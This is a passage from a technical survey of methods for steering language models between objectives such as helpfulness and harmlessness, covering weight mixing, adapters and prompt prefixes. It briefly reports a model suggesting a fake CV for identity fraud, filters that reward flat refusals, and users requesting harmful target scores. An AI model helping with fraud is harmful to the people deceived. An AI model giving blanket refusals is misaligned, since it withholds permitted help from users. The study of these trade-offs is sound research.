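| Objectives | Rewarded soups | $b=0.6$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
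| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Every value of $b$ beat rewarded soups, but the best value differed between pairs. To choose $b$ without three full sets of runs, Xie and colleagues trained with each value for 20% of the usual steps and compared hypervolumes. In these short runs, 0.6 had the highest hypervolume for all three pairs. Xie and colleagues write that 0.6 was also best for factuality and completeness after full training, but their results show a slightly higher hypervolume for 0.8. The short runs identified the best value for only one pair, though on the other two the hypervolume for 0.6 was within 0.03 of the best.

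Using a mix seems to matter more than its exact proportions. Eight sets of training shares, which did not follow the formula, also beat rewarded soups on every pair. Four of them had a better average rank than the formula with $b=0.8$.

Xie and colleagues also tested the method on Llama 2 7B. Hypervolume rose from 1.06 with rewarded soups to 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness and humour, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two qualities of Reddit summaries. However, the method also moves the finished soup 10% to 50% further from the starting model. This step improved the front in a separate test on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the mixed rewards may not account for the whole gain. The evaluations used reward models and GPT-4 but no human raters.

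### Vectors between opposite preferences

An expert's parameters differ from the starting model's for many reasons besides its objective. It may also have picked up the format or typical length of its training examples. *Preference vectors* are meant to isolate the objective by training two models on opposite preferences, for instance one that prefers the more helpful response in each pair and one that prefers the less helpful. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a direction for helpfulness, and the user chooses how far to move in each direction:

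$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i c_i\,(\theta_i^{+}-\theta_i^{-})$$

Suppose training changes two parameters by (3, 1) in the helpful model and by (−1, 1) in the unhelpful one. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the vector (4, 0), which leaves out the change that both models share. Adding a new objective requires training two more models but not retraining the old ones.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), which introduced preference vectors, reports better helpfulness than the baselines, comparable harmlessness and smooth control. Karouzos and Aletras later got less favourable results. They built the vectors from four DPO adapters, two for helpfulness and two for harmlessness, and used reward models to score answers to 1,354 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Before computing hypervolume, they rescaled the scores so that −9 became 0 and 9 became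 1. On Qwen3.5-9B, preference vectors had a hypervolume of 0.684, almost the same as the unmodified model's 0.685, while a plain average of two single-objective experts had 0.743.

Control was unreliable too. The harmlessness score fell in five of the ten steps that increased the weight on harmlessness. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, preference vectors scored 0.714, above the unmodified model's 0.697 but below the plain average's 0.748. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of subtracting opposites, because the plain average used experts that learned by generating responses and receiving rewards for them, while the preference vectors came from stored pairs of responses.

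### Training the averaged model

In all the methods so far, developers train only the components, not their combination. Conditional language policy (CLP), the method of Wang and colleagues that draws random preference weights during training, trains the combination directly. It keeps one set of parameters $\theta_i$ per objective and generates each training response with the averaged model $\theta_w=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$, where the $w_i$ are the preference weights. It then uses the reward for that response to update the parameter sets.

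Each set's gradient is the averaged model's gradient multiplied by that set's preference weight. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), the first set's gradient is four times as large as the second's. A set with zero weight receives no gradient. Over many steps, training makes the sets work both alone and in combination.

Keeping a full copy of the network for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Wang and colleagues compared three versions:

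| Version | Parameters with a copy for each objective | Behaviour as the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All of them | Wide, evenly spaced front |
| Attention | Attention layers only | Nearly as wide, with about 20% of the extra memory |
| Last layer | The layer that produces the logits | Scores mostly cluster in a small region |

Most of the tests used T5 models with 220 million parameters to write one-sentence summaries of news articles. The three rewards measured word overlap with a human-written summary, factual consistency and general quality. The factual consistency reward favoured short summaries, while the other two favoured detailed ones. Rewarded soups used the same total number of training steps, divided between the experts.

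With two rewards, the full and attention versions beat rewarded soups over most of the front. With three, the soups won when all the weight was on a single reward, as expected, since each expert had trained only for that case. The full version consistently won at intermediate weights. In a larger test with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model and 11-billion-parameter reward models, the ranking was similar and the last-layer version again collapsed to a small region.

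Wang and colleagues also found that drawing training weights near the extremes more often widened the fronts but sometimes made them slightly worse.

Reward models can be misleading, so Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared summaries of 2,000 articles. It judged conciseness when the weights favoured the factual reward, and quality when they favoured the quality reward. Compared with rewarded soups, the win rate was 9.5 percentage points higher for the attention version, 4.9 points higher for the full version and 3.1 points lower for the last-layer version. The full version's extra copies did not clearly help, since the attention version did better here.

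Raising the weight on the reward for factual consistency can change a summary but doesn't guarantee that it is correct, as one article shows. The article was about the radio presenter Dave Cash, who had worked with another DJ, Kenny Everett. With a high weight on factual consistency, the full version wrote, "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With a high weight on word overlap, it added details and called the presenter Kenny Cash. The last-layer version produced the same sentence, with the wrong name, at all three settings. The attention version also used the wrong name at every setting, even when factual consistency had a weight of 0.8.

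#### Preferences as singular values

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, use far fewer parameters to carry the preference. They write an adapter as a sum of simple directions, each the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$, with a number called a *singular value* that sets its strength. Most of the directions are the same for every user. One more direction for each objective has a strength proportional to its preference weight:

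$$W=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^\top+s\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top$$

The scale $s$ is a number learned for each weight matrix. It is needed because the ordinary singular values in their experiments ranged from about 0.00001 to 0.01, so raw preference weights such as 0.5 would have overwhelmed them. Training draws random preference weights, inserts them into every layer and optimises the resulting model for those weights. Wang and colleagues consider this a special case of CLP.

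Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front under assumptions they call easy to satisfy. One assumption is that the network can reach the optimum for every preference, which is much of what a user would want the theorem to establish. This assumption is doubtful when only one direction per objective changes in each matrix.

Their method can also minimise the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score instead of maximising a weighted sum, which lets it target points where the Pareto front curves inward. However, the shortfalls are calculated from mean scores, so a model that answers fully half the time and refuses the other half can still beat one that always gives a partial answer.

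Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea on problems with up to ten objectives and report clear gains over rewarded soups. Karouzos and Aletras obtained little control from their adaptation of Panacea. On Qwen3.5-9B, its spans were 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.12 for harmlessness, and its hypervolume was 0.691, barely above the unmodified model's. The shared training settings may not have suited it. Its preference scale started at zero, and scores so close to the unmodified model's suggest that 500 updates changed the model very little.

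### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, gives each objective a whole adapter and trains the adapters together. For preference weights $w$, a layer's weights are

$$W(w)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i w_i\,B_iA_i$$

The experiments used adapters of rank $r=8$. Every $B_i$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the base model for every preference. An average of separately trained adapters can have the same form as a combination of jointly trained ones, so the two methods differ in how they train the adapters.

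LambdaMix builds on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Here the mixed model generates eight responses to each prompt, and reward functions score each one on every objective. The software then normalises each objective separately within the group and adds the results:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}},\qquad U=\sum_i w_i\,\tilde r_i$$

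It normalises $U$ again over the whole batch and updates every adapter with a positive weight. The same preference weights therefore determine which model generates the responses and which responses the update favours.

Suppose a group has three responses with helpfulness scores of 2, 4 and 6 and harmlessness scores of 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0. With equal weights on the raw scores, the last response is the best. After normalisation, the helpfulness scores are −1, 0 and 1 and the harmlessness scores are 1, 0 and −1, so all three responses tie. Normalising stops a reward with a large scale from dominating, but a difference of 0.2 in harmlessness now counts as much as a difference of 4 in helpfulness.

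CLP draws new preference weights throughout training, while LambdaMix cycles through only four sets: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random choice. All four begin at equal weights and then spread out, to avoid a sudden start. By the 30th of 500 updates, the first two put about 98% of the weight on one objective. Most of the training therefore alternates between improving one adapter alone on its own objective and improving the equal mixture on both. The model's behaviour at a weight such as 0.3 depends largely on interpolation.

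#### Which part gives control

An ablation on Qwen3.5-9B tested whether the preference needs to change both the adapter mixture and the reward weights during training. Each variant had the same architecture, starting parameters, data and training budget, and Karouzos and Aletras tested all of them at the same eleven mixtures. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness, which come from reward models, were:

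| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights gave hardly more control than varying neither. Under the formula, if only the mixture varies, every mixture is trained towards the same equal balance, so they all learn similar behaviour. If only the reward weights vary, the model always uses the sum of the two adapters in equal parts. Training then doesn't assign helpfulness to one adapter and harmlessness to the other, so changing their proportions later has little effect.

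The pattern was the same on two tasks that did not use these reward models. One combined school mathematics problems from GSM8K with instructions on format, length or word use. A program checked the answer and whether the instructions were followed. Accuracy had a span of 0.287 when both the mixture and the reward weights varied, 0.050 when only the mixture did and 0.017 when only the reward weights did. The other task, based on the synthetic dataset SynthPAI, was to rewrite online comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer. A language model judged what each comment revealed. On the 111 test comments, steering changed that judgement for a net eight comments when both parts varied, and for one or two in the other variants.

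Varying the mixture and the rewards together gives the user control, but it accounts for less than half of LambdaMix's improvement in hypervolume over averaged single-objective experts. The variant that never varied the preference scored 0.820, compared with 0.743 for the experts on the same model, so about three fifths of the improvement exists without any preference training. One possible cause is that the experts had one rank-8 adapter each during training and LambdaMix had two.

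LambdaMix's wide spans are also somewhat puzzling. At its extreme settings, it trains one adapter on one objective, as in training a single-objective expert, but with only about a quarter of the updates. Yet averaging the two experts gave spans of only 0.51 and 0.73. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that the adapters benefit from feedback on responses they produce together, but the ablation does not test this directly.

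#### Averaged experts and the effect of normalisation

The next table compares hypervolume across all models and tasks. The averaged experts are two adapters that Karouzos and Aletras trained separately with normalised rewards and then interpolated.

| Task | Model | Averaged experts | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0.624 | 0.763 | 0.703 |
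| | Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.743 | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.748 | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Mathematics and instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.414 | 0.529 | 0.514 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.737 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.810 | 0.759 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 | 0.386 | 0.438 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.360 | 0.446 | 0.455 |

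LambdaMix beat the averaged experts in nine of the ten cases, and the version without separate normalisation beat them in all ten. More elaborate ways of merging the experts, such as DARE and TIES, still did worse than LambdaMix on helpfulness and harmlessness. DARE drops 90% of each adapter's changes and enlarges the rest. TIES keeps only the largest fifth and resolves conflicts between positive and negative changes. On Qwen3.5-9B, DARE, TIES and their combination had hypervolumes between 0.738 and 0.745, practically the same as the plain average. Choosing the two coefficients independently, without requiring them to sum to one, raised the hypervolume to 0.760.

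Separate normalisation helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the reward models have no common scale. It hurt Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.6-27B on mathematics with instructions, and both models on rewriting. The largest loss was for Qwen3-4B on mathematics, where hypervolume was 0.656 with normalisation and 0.737 without it.

On these two tasks, all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so normalisation has less to correct. It may distort the balance by exaggerating an objective on which the responses rarely differ. If seven of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the wrong one scores 0.88 below the group's mean, which normalisation turns into −2.5. If half are correct, a wrong answer gets only −0.9. How much accuracy counts in the update therefore depends on how many other answers in the group are right. Karouzos and Aletras offer this kind of distortion as a possible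 explanation but do not test it separately.

Normalisation can make control more orderly even when it lowers hypervolume. For Qwen3.6-27B on the rewriting task, it removed three reversals in the score for hiding personal clues, although five of the eleven settings then gave identical scores. On the mathematics task, the same model had no reversals with normalisation and one without it. As the weight on accuracy increased from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. Part of this conflict comes from formatting requirements, because an answer counted as correct only inside a marked block, while some instructions asked for a single JSON object or a very short response.

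All of these experiments used two objectives. With more objectives, each adapter would have to work in many more combinations, and a cycle of four preference settings would cover a much smaller share of them.

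## Experiments on models trained to read preferences in the prompt

Prefix conditioning needs a single network and no mixing step, because the preference is written in the prompt as ordinary text. It can be written as *target scores* or *relative weights*. Target scores are the scores that each reward model should give, such as 4 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Relative weights are the preference weights themselves.

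Rewards-in-Context (RiC) uses target scores. A request for a very harmless answer of ordinary helpfulness looks like this, with the software's two text markers described in words:

> How do I open a locked suitcase? (harmlessness marker) 3.0 (helpfulness marker) 0.0

The scores come after the question, so they are a "prefix" only to the answer. RiC rescales each reward so that the training responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To write this prompt, a user has to know that 3.0 is very high and 0.0 is average, and should have some idea whether any answer could earn both scores.

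MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses relative weights. This is a shortened paraphrase of a full prompt:

> Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. Follow these weights, and if the objectives conflict, favour the one with the larger weight. Helpfulness means a thorough, factual answer with details. Harmlessness means leaving out anything unsafe or unethical. How do I open a locked suitcase?

Here the user only has to know what the objectives mean and how much each one matters. The effect of "80%" still depends on the scales of the reward models used in training, which the user never sees.

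### SteerLM: learning from labelled responses

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed conditioning on several attributes as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they criticised for building in values that users cannot control at run time. Developers first train an attribute prediction model on responses that people have rated for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. That model then labels a larger collection of responses. Developers fine-tune a language model to reproduce each response given its prompt and labels, and can also train it further on new responses that it writes. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 70B, with a 13B model predicting nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4.

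This training never checks whether a new response has the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out this gap and describes SteerLM 2.0, which tries to close it. The original SteerLM model writes several responses to each prompt, and a second round of training moves the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Here $a$ stands for the requested scores. A response becomes more likely if it was already a plausible answer to the prompt $x$ and the reward model gives it those scores.

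SteerLM also learns mostly from existing datasets rather than its own outputs, which can shift it away from its usual way of writing. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a re-implementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model on a dialogue task and had very high perplexity, meaning its text was improbable. The re-implementation differed from the original recipe, so this is only weak evidence of how the original behaves.

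### Rewards-in-Context: from weights to target scores

RiC uses the same kind of supervised fine-tuning but targets the trade-offs between objectives. Reward models score every response in a dataset, RiC writes the scores into the prompt to one decimal place, and the language model learns to reproduce the response. Bad responses are useful too, because they show the model what kind of response gets a low score.

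Few responses in an ordinary dataset score near the Pareto front. RiC therefore adds an online stage, in which the model generates 20,000 new responses to prompts that specify the maximum score on every objective except one and a random score on the remaining one. Reward models score these responses, and RiC discards those that fall below a threshold, usually the 70th percentile, on every objective. It then fine-tunes the model on the rest, along with original examples that pass the same filter. Because one high score is enough to pass, the filter keeps a flat refusal if its harmlessness is in the top 30%, however unhelpful it is.

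Users usually think in relative weights, so RiC needs a rule that converts weights into target scores. The obvious rule moves each target in proportion to its weight:

$$R_i=r_i^{\min}+w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. At equal weights, this asks for a middling score on both objectives, even for a question that has an excellent answer on both. *Rewards-in-Context* derives alternatives from an optimisation problem with a setting $p$. With $p=2$, each weight in the formula is divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With $p=\infty$ and $N$ objectives, every objective with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the maximum as its target, and an objective with a smaller weight gets

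$$R_i=r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})$$

For two objectives whose scores range from −2 to 3, the three rules give these targets for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Proportional | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3.0, −2.0 | 3.0, −2.0 | 3.0, −2.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.0, −1.0 | 2.9, −0.8 | 3.0, 0.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0, 3.0 |

With Llama 2 7B, both alternatives gave better fronts than the proportional rule on an assistant task and on summarizing Reddit posts. The alternatives performed about equally well, so RiC uses the simpler one, $p=\infty$.

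#### When the requested scores cannot occur together

At equal weights, RiC's default rule asks for the highest score on both objectives, which may be impossible. Supervised fine-tuning on scored examples teaches the model, in the ideal case, to sample from the training responses that have the requested scores $R$:

$$\pi(y\mid x,R)\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\,r(x,y)=R\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if the response has those scores and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain ten answers to the suitcase question: four refusals that score (3, −2), four full answers that score (−2, 3), and two careful answers that score (1, 1). A request for (1, 1) then gives a careful answer. For (3, 3), every response has probability zero, so the formula gives no distribution. A real network will still write something, but its training doesn't determine whether that is a refusal, a full answer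 or a compromise.

The derivation of the mapping does not remove this problem. It assumes that each objective's score rises with its own target, regardless of the other targets, and it represents the conflict between objectives with a shape fixed in advance by the choice of $p$. With $p=\infty$, that shape allows every objective to reach its maximum at once. The mapping also sets the same targets for every question, although a question about yogurt's health benefits may have an answer that is excellent on both objectives and the suitcase question may not.

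Asking for too much seems to work better than asking for too little, since the default rule beat the proportional one. The evidence is indirect, because *Rewards-in-Context* reports scores averaged over 2,000 prompts, and an average does not show how close any single answer came to its target.

RiC's fronts were better than those of per-preference training and rewarded soups on both tasks, according to the reward models used in training. The advantage was large on summaries. *Rewards-in-Context* suggests this was because the baselines lost some of the base model's faithfulness to the posts when they first learned to imitate preferred summaries, while RiC could recover it by requesting a high faithfulness score. RiC's online stage improved its fronts further.

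In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) trained RiC for up to three epochs, or passes through the data. It had a well-spread front early on and then stopped improving. The formula above suggests that this happens because supervised fine-tuning imitates the responses in its data, so more passes add little once the model matches them.

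### Two related methods

Controllable preference optimisation (2024) also writes a desired level for each objective into the prompt, but trains on comparisons between responses, in the style of DPO. Gupta and colleagues object that the method needs a score on every objective for every training response. Preference datasets usually cover one objective each, so developers would have to collect the missing scores.

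Directional preference alignment (2024) also puts the preference in the prompt. Like RiC, it alternates supervised fine-tuning with rejection sampling, in which the model generates responses and reward models select which to keep for training.

### MO-ODPO: comparing the model's own responses

Gupta and colleagues trained the model on comparisons between responses instead of examples to imitate. Their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), puts the relative weights in a short instruction before the question, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model writes two responses, reward models score them on each objective, and the response with the higher weighted reward becomes the preferred one. The reward models receive the original question without the weights.

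Suppose one response to the suitcase question scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the weighted rewards are 0.76 and 0.48, so the first response wins. With a weight of 0.2, they are 0.34 and 0.72, so the second wins. Training therefore favors different responses under different prefixes. The winner changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.55.

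Training then minimises the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x')}\Big)$$

Here $x'$ is the question with its prefix, $y^+$ the winning response, $y^-$ the losing response and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The loss falls as the winner's probability, relative to its probability under the starting model, rises compared with the loser's. Lee and colleagues note that the loss depends only on which response won, not on by how much.

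#### Sampling the weights

For each training prompt, MO-ODPO draws a set of weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, and rounds them to one decimal place. The distribution has a positive parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective. If all the parameters are 1, every combination of weights is equally likely. Values below 1 favour putting most of the weight on a few objectives, and values above 1 favour spreading it more evenly. With two objectives, the first weight falls between 0.25 and 0.75 in 33% of draws when both parameters are 0.5, 50% when they are 1, and 90% when they are 5.

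Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of PaLM 2, now an old model family. One task was answering assistant questions, with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with general quality and factual consistency as objectives. Across eleven settings of the objective weights, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of RiC, rewarded soups and a version of prefix conditioning trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not dominate the front of a soup of experts also trained with online DPO, which was the widest and had the highest scores on single objectives. However, that soup's compromises between objectives were worse because each expert did poorly on the objective it had not been trained for.

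These scores came from the reward models that MO-ODPO trained on, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 of its responses with those of each baseline. Gemini judged helpfulness when the helpfulness weight was 0.8 and harmlessness when the harmlessness weight was 0.8. A method won on a prompt only if it was better on one of these dimensions and at least tied on the other. A judgment counted only if it was the same in both orders of presentation. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'. Its advantage was smallest over prefix conditioning with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the prefix itself may account for much of the result.

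One test question was how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning suggested a fake CV and made-up skills. Both models refused at a weight of 0.2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in the prompt can guide the result but don't guarantee it.

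### MOC: weights that are also targets

He and colleagues combine the two kinds of prefix. Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), puts relative weights in the prompt, each after its own marker, but during training it also treats them as target scores. It maximises

$$c_1\sum_i w_i J_i\;-\;c_2\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}(\bar R,w)-\phi\big)$$

where $J_i$ is the usual training objective for reward $i$, $\bar R$ is the list of mean rewards, and MSE is the mean squared difference between those rewards and the weights. The penalty applies only when this difference exceeds a tolerance $\phi$. The software recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ as training proceeds, looking for an update that improves both terms.

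The penalty addresses jumps like the one between all fish and all wood in the toy task. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 now set targets of 0.51 and 0.49, so similar preferences have similar solutions. On that task, a single MOC model came close to both the Pareto front and the requested proportions.

If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and a language model's mean rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the penalty pushes the second reward down toward 0.2, even if keeping it at 0.5 would not lower the first. The first term pushes the second reward up, and the balance depends on $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\phi$. The targets also make sense only if the rewards lie roughly between 0 and 1. If a reward model scores most answers between 5 and 10, the language model could meet a target of 0.8 only by giving much worse answers.

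He and colleagues tested MOC on assistant questions, mainly with Llama 2, and scored it with reward models. They measured control with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if the results are in the same order as the requested weights and −1 if the order is reversed.

| Measure | Objectives | MOC | RiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Humour and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 |
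| Hypervolume | Humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 |
| | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 |
| Mean distance between results | Humour and helpfulness | 1.44 | 1.26 |
| | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.60 | 1.36 |

Eleven settings give 55 pairs of results, so a tau of 0.78 corresponds to about six pairs in the wrong order. Even a perfect tau does not guarantee that raising an objective's weight raises its score, because He et al. order the results by the angle of the two scores from a fixed point. For example, if that point is (0, 0) and raising the weight on objective 1 moves the scores from (2, 2) to (1.9, 1), the angle moves in the requested direction even though the score on objective 1 falls.

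MOC was trained on eleven fixed settings and handled four random, unseen sets of weights with no obvious drop in performance. This was interpolation, since the training settings included both ends of the range.

### MAESTRO: choosing which weights to practise

MO-ODPO and MOC fix the distribution of weights before training. Lee and colleagues let it change during training, so that the model trains more on the preferences it serves badly. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on the raw weighted reward and, motivated by the worst-case objective from the theory, added an *adversary* that controls the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the weights.

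All parameters start at 1. In each round, the software draws eight sets of weights, has the model answer one prompt under each, and gives each answer a payoff $R_j$. It then computes, for each objective $i$,

$$\hat g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}(R_j-b)\,\big(\log w_{j,i}-\psi(\alpha_i)+\psi(S)\big),\qquad \alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta\hat g_i}$$

where $B$ is the number of answers, $b$ is the mean payoff, $S$ is the sum of the parameters and $\eta$ is a step size, 0.1 for two objectives. The function $\psi$, called the digamma function, makes the second bracket the amount by which the logarithm of the weight exceeds its expected value. If answers with a large weight on objective $i$ have high payoffs, $\hat g_i$ is positive and $\alpha_i$ falls, so later rounds put less weight on that objective.

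Suppose there are two answers, one at weights of (0.9, 0.1) with a payoff of 0.6 and one at (0.1, 0.9) with a payoff of 0.4. The first parameter then falls from 1 to 0.989 and the second rises to 1.011, which shifts training slightly towards the second objective, where the model did worse. If answers at balanced weights do worst, both parameters rise and balanced weights are sampled more often. After each adversary update, the model trains on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution.

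Keeping the parameters between 0.001 and 100 prevents the distribution from shrinking to a single preference. Lee and colleagues show that, for two objectives, the upper limit leaves the worst average the adversary can find at most about $0.14L$ above the true worst case, provided the weighted reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of total change in the weights.

#### Scoring by rank

To limit the effect of reward scale, the adversary's payoff replaces each answer's raw score $r_j$ with its approximate rank in the batch:

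$$\tilde r_j=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\sigma\big(\tau(r_j-r_k)\big)$$

The payoff is the weighted sum of these ranks over the objectives. With $\tau=1$, three answers that score 0, 1 and 5 get 0.14, 0.37 and 0.99. A very large $\tau$ would give the exact ranks, 0, 0.5 and 1, which don't show that the first two scores were close.

The details of this scoring hardly matter in practice. Values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5 gave similar fronts, as did rescaling each reward by its known minimum and maximum instead of ranking. The main benefit of ranks is that developers don't need to know those limits in advance. Lee and colleagues also say that the update is a heuristic, not an exact step on the worst-case objective, because each payoff depends on the other answers in the batch. The support for using the adversary therefore comes mostly from experiments.

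### When different prefixes give the same answer

A model trained on prefixes can learn to ignore them. In this failure, called *collapse*, different prefixes lead to nearly the same output, so the spans are close to zero. In a milder form, the model has two behaviours, such as answering and refusing, with nothing in between.

The distribution of training weights affects this strongly, and the best choice depends on the objectives. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed distributions in their own training set-up:

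| Dirichlet parameters | Emphasis | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Extremes | Worse than centre-heavy | Spread-out front |
| 1, 1 | None | Worse than centre-heavy | Better than centre-heavy |
| 5, 5 | Centre | Best of the three | Collapse |

Gupta and colleagues had already seen a similar contrast with MO-ODPO. On assistant questions, where the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, higher parameter values gave better control, while low ones produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. The best value was 1.0. On summaries, higher values made the results cluster around one point, and the best value was 0.7.

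Differences in how strongly the objectives conflict may explain this. If one of two responses is better on both objectives, it wins at every setting of the weights, and the model learns nothing about the prefix from that pair. Before any training on these rewards, Lee and colleagues measured how often their reward models ranked two responses in opposite orders. This happened for 74% of pairs with harmlessness and helpfulness, 62% to 64% with humour and helpfulness, and 56% with two qualities of summaries. When the rewards are strongly and evenly opposed, even changing a weight from 0.45 to 0.55 can change the winner, so the model can learn to read the prefix from training on weights near the centre. When they conflict less, the winner may change only at more extreme weights, which are rarely sampled if sampling favours the centre. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. At one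 point, Lee and colleagues call humour and helpfulness the more conflicting pair, but their measurements contradict this.

The adversary removes the need to guess which sampling distribution to use. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it matched the span of centre-heavy sampling and had better trade-offs along the whole front. For humour and helpfulness, its advantage was larger, and it covered parts of the front that none of the fixed distributions reached. However, it can't produce a range of trade-offs when the objectives don't conflict. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's results collapsed to a single point, and even per-preference training spread out only slightly.

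The base model and the training method can also cause collapse. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with adapters on Llama 2 7B. They tuned its learning rate, weight distribution and penalty, but its fronts stayed collapsed, and extra epochs improved the scores without spreading them out. Gupta and colleagues had trained all the parameters of PaLM 2, and even then the front was narrow after one epoch and widened later. Lee and colleagues suspect that MO-ODPO depends on a base model that already produces clearly different responses, since comparing two similar responses provides little training signal. They attribute the failure to their set-up rather than to the method.

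The KL penalty can also limit a single model's progress on each objective. The part of its behaviour that does not depend on the prefix is trained on each of $M$ objectives with an average weight of only $1/M$, while an expert is trained on its own objective at full weight. With the same penalty $\beta$, that shared behaviour moves less towards each objective than an expert does. Lee and colleagues calculate that dividing $\beta$ by $M$ would correct for this, and a weaker penalty did improve MAESTRO's fronts. Those runs also allowed more total drift from the reference model, which may explain some of the improvement.

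### What the model learns from the words

Because the prefix names the objectives, one can ask a trained model to balance a pair it never trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and tested it on humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. Both models traced most of a Pareto front and covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model did with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to follow a stated preference, not just to associate certain numbers with certain answers.

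The test supports a narrower version of that claim, because helpfulness was in both pairs and only one objective was new. The prefix also described humour as brief and casual, and helpfulness as thorough and detailed. If a model had learned to shorten its answers when the helpfulness weight fell, its answers would already change in the right direction. Two new objectives, such as formality and optimism, would be a harder test.

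Without the instructions and descriptions that normally follow the weights, MAESTRO lost coverage at the extremes of the front, especially for humour and helpfulness. "Humorous" is vaguer than "harmless", and the humour reward model mostly favoured short, casual replies, which few people would guess from its name. The ablation removed both the general instructions and the descriptions, so it can't separate their effects.

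MAESTRO's lead over other methods was widest on the dataset with the longer questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer text weakens a prefix unless training has directly rewarded the model for following it. *Rewards-in-Context* warns that malicious users could request harmful target scores, so a product that lets users write their own preferences would need extra filters.

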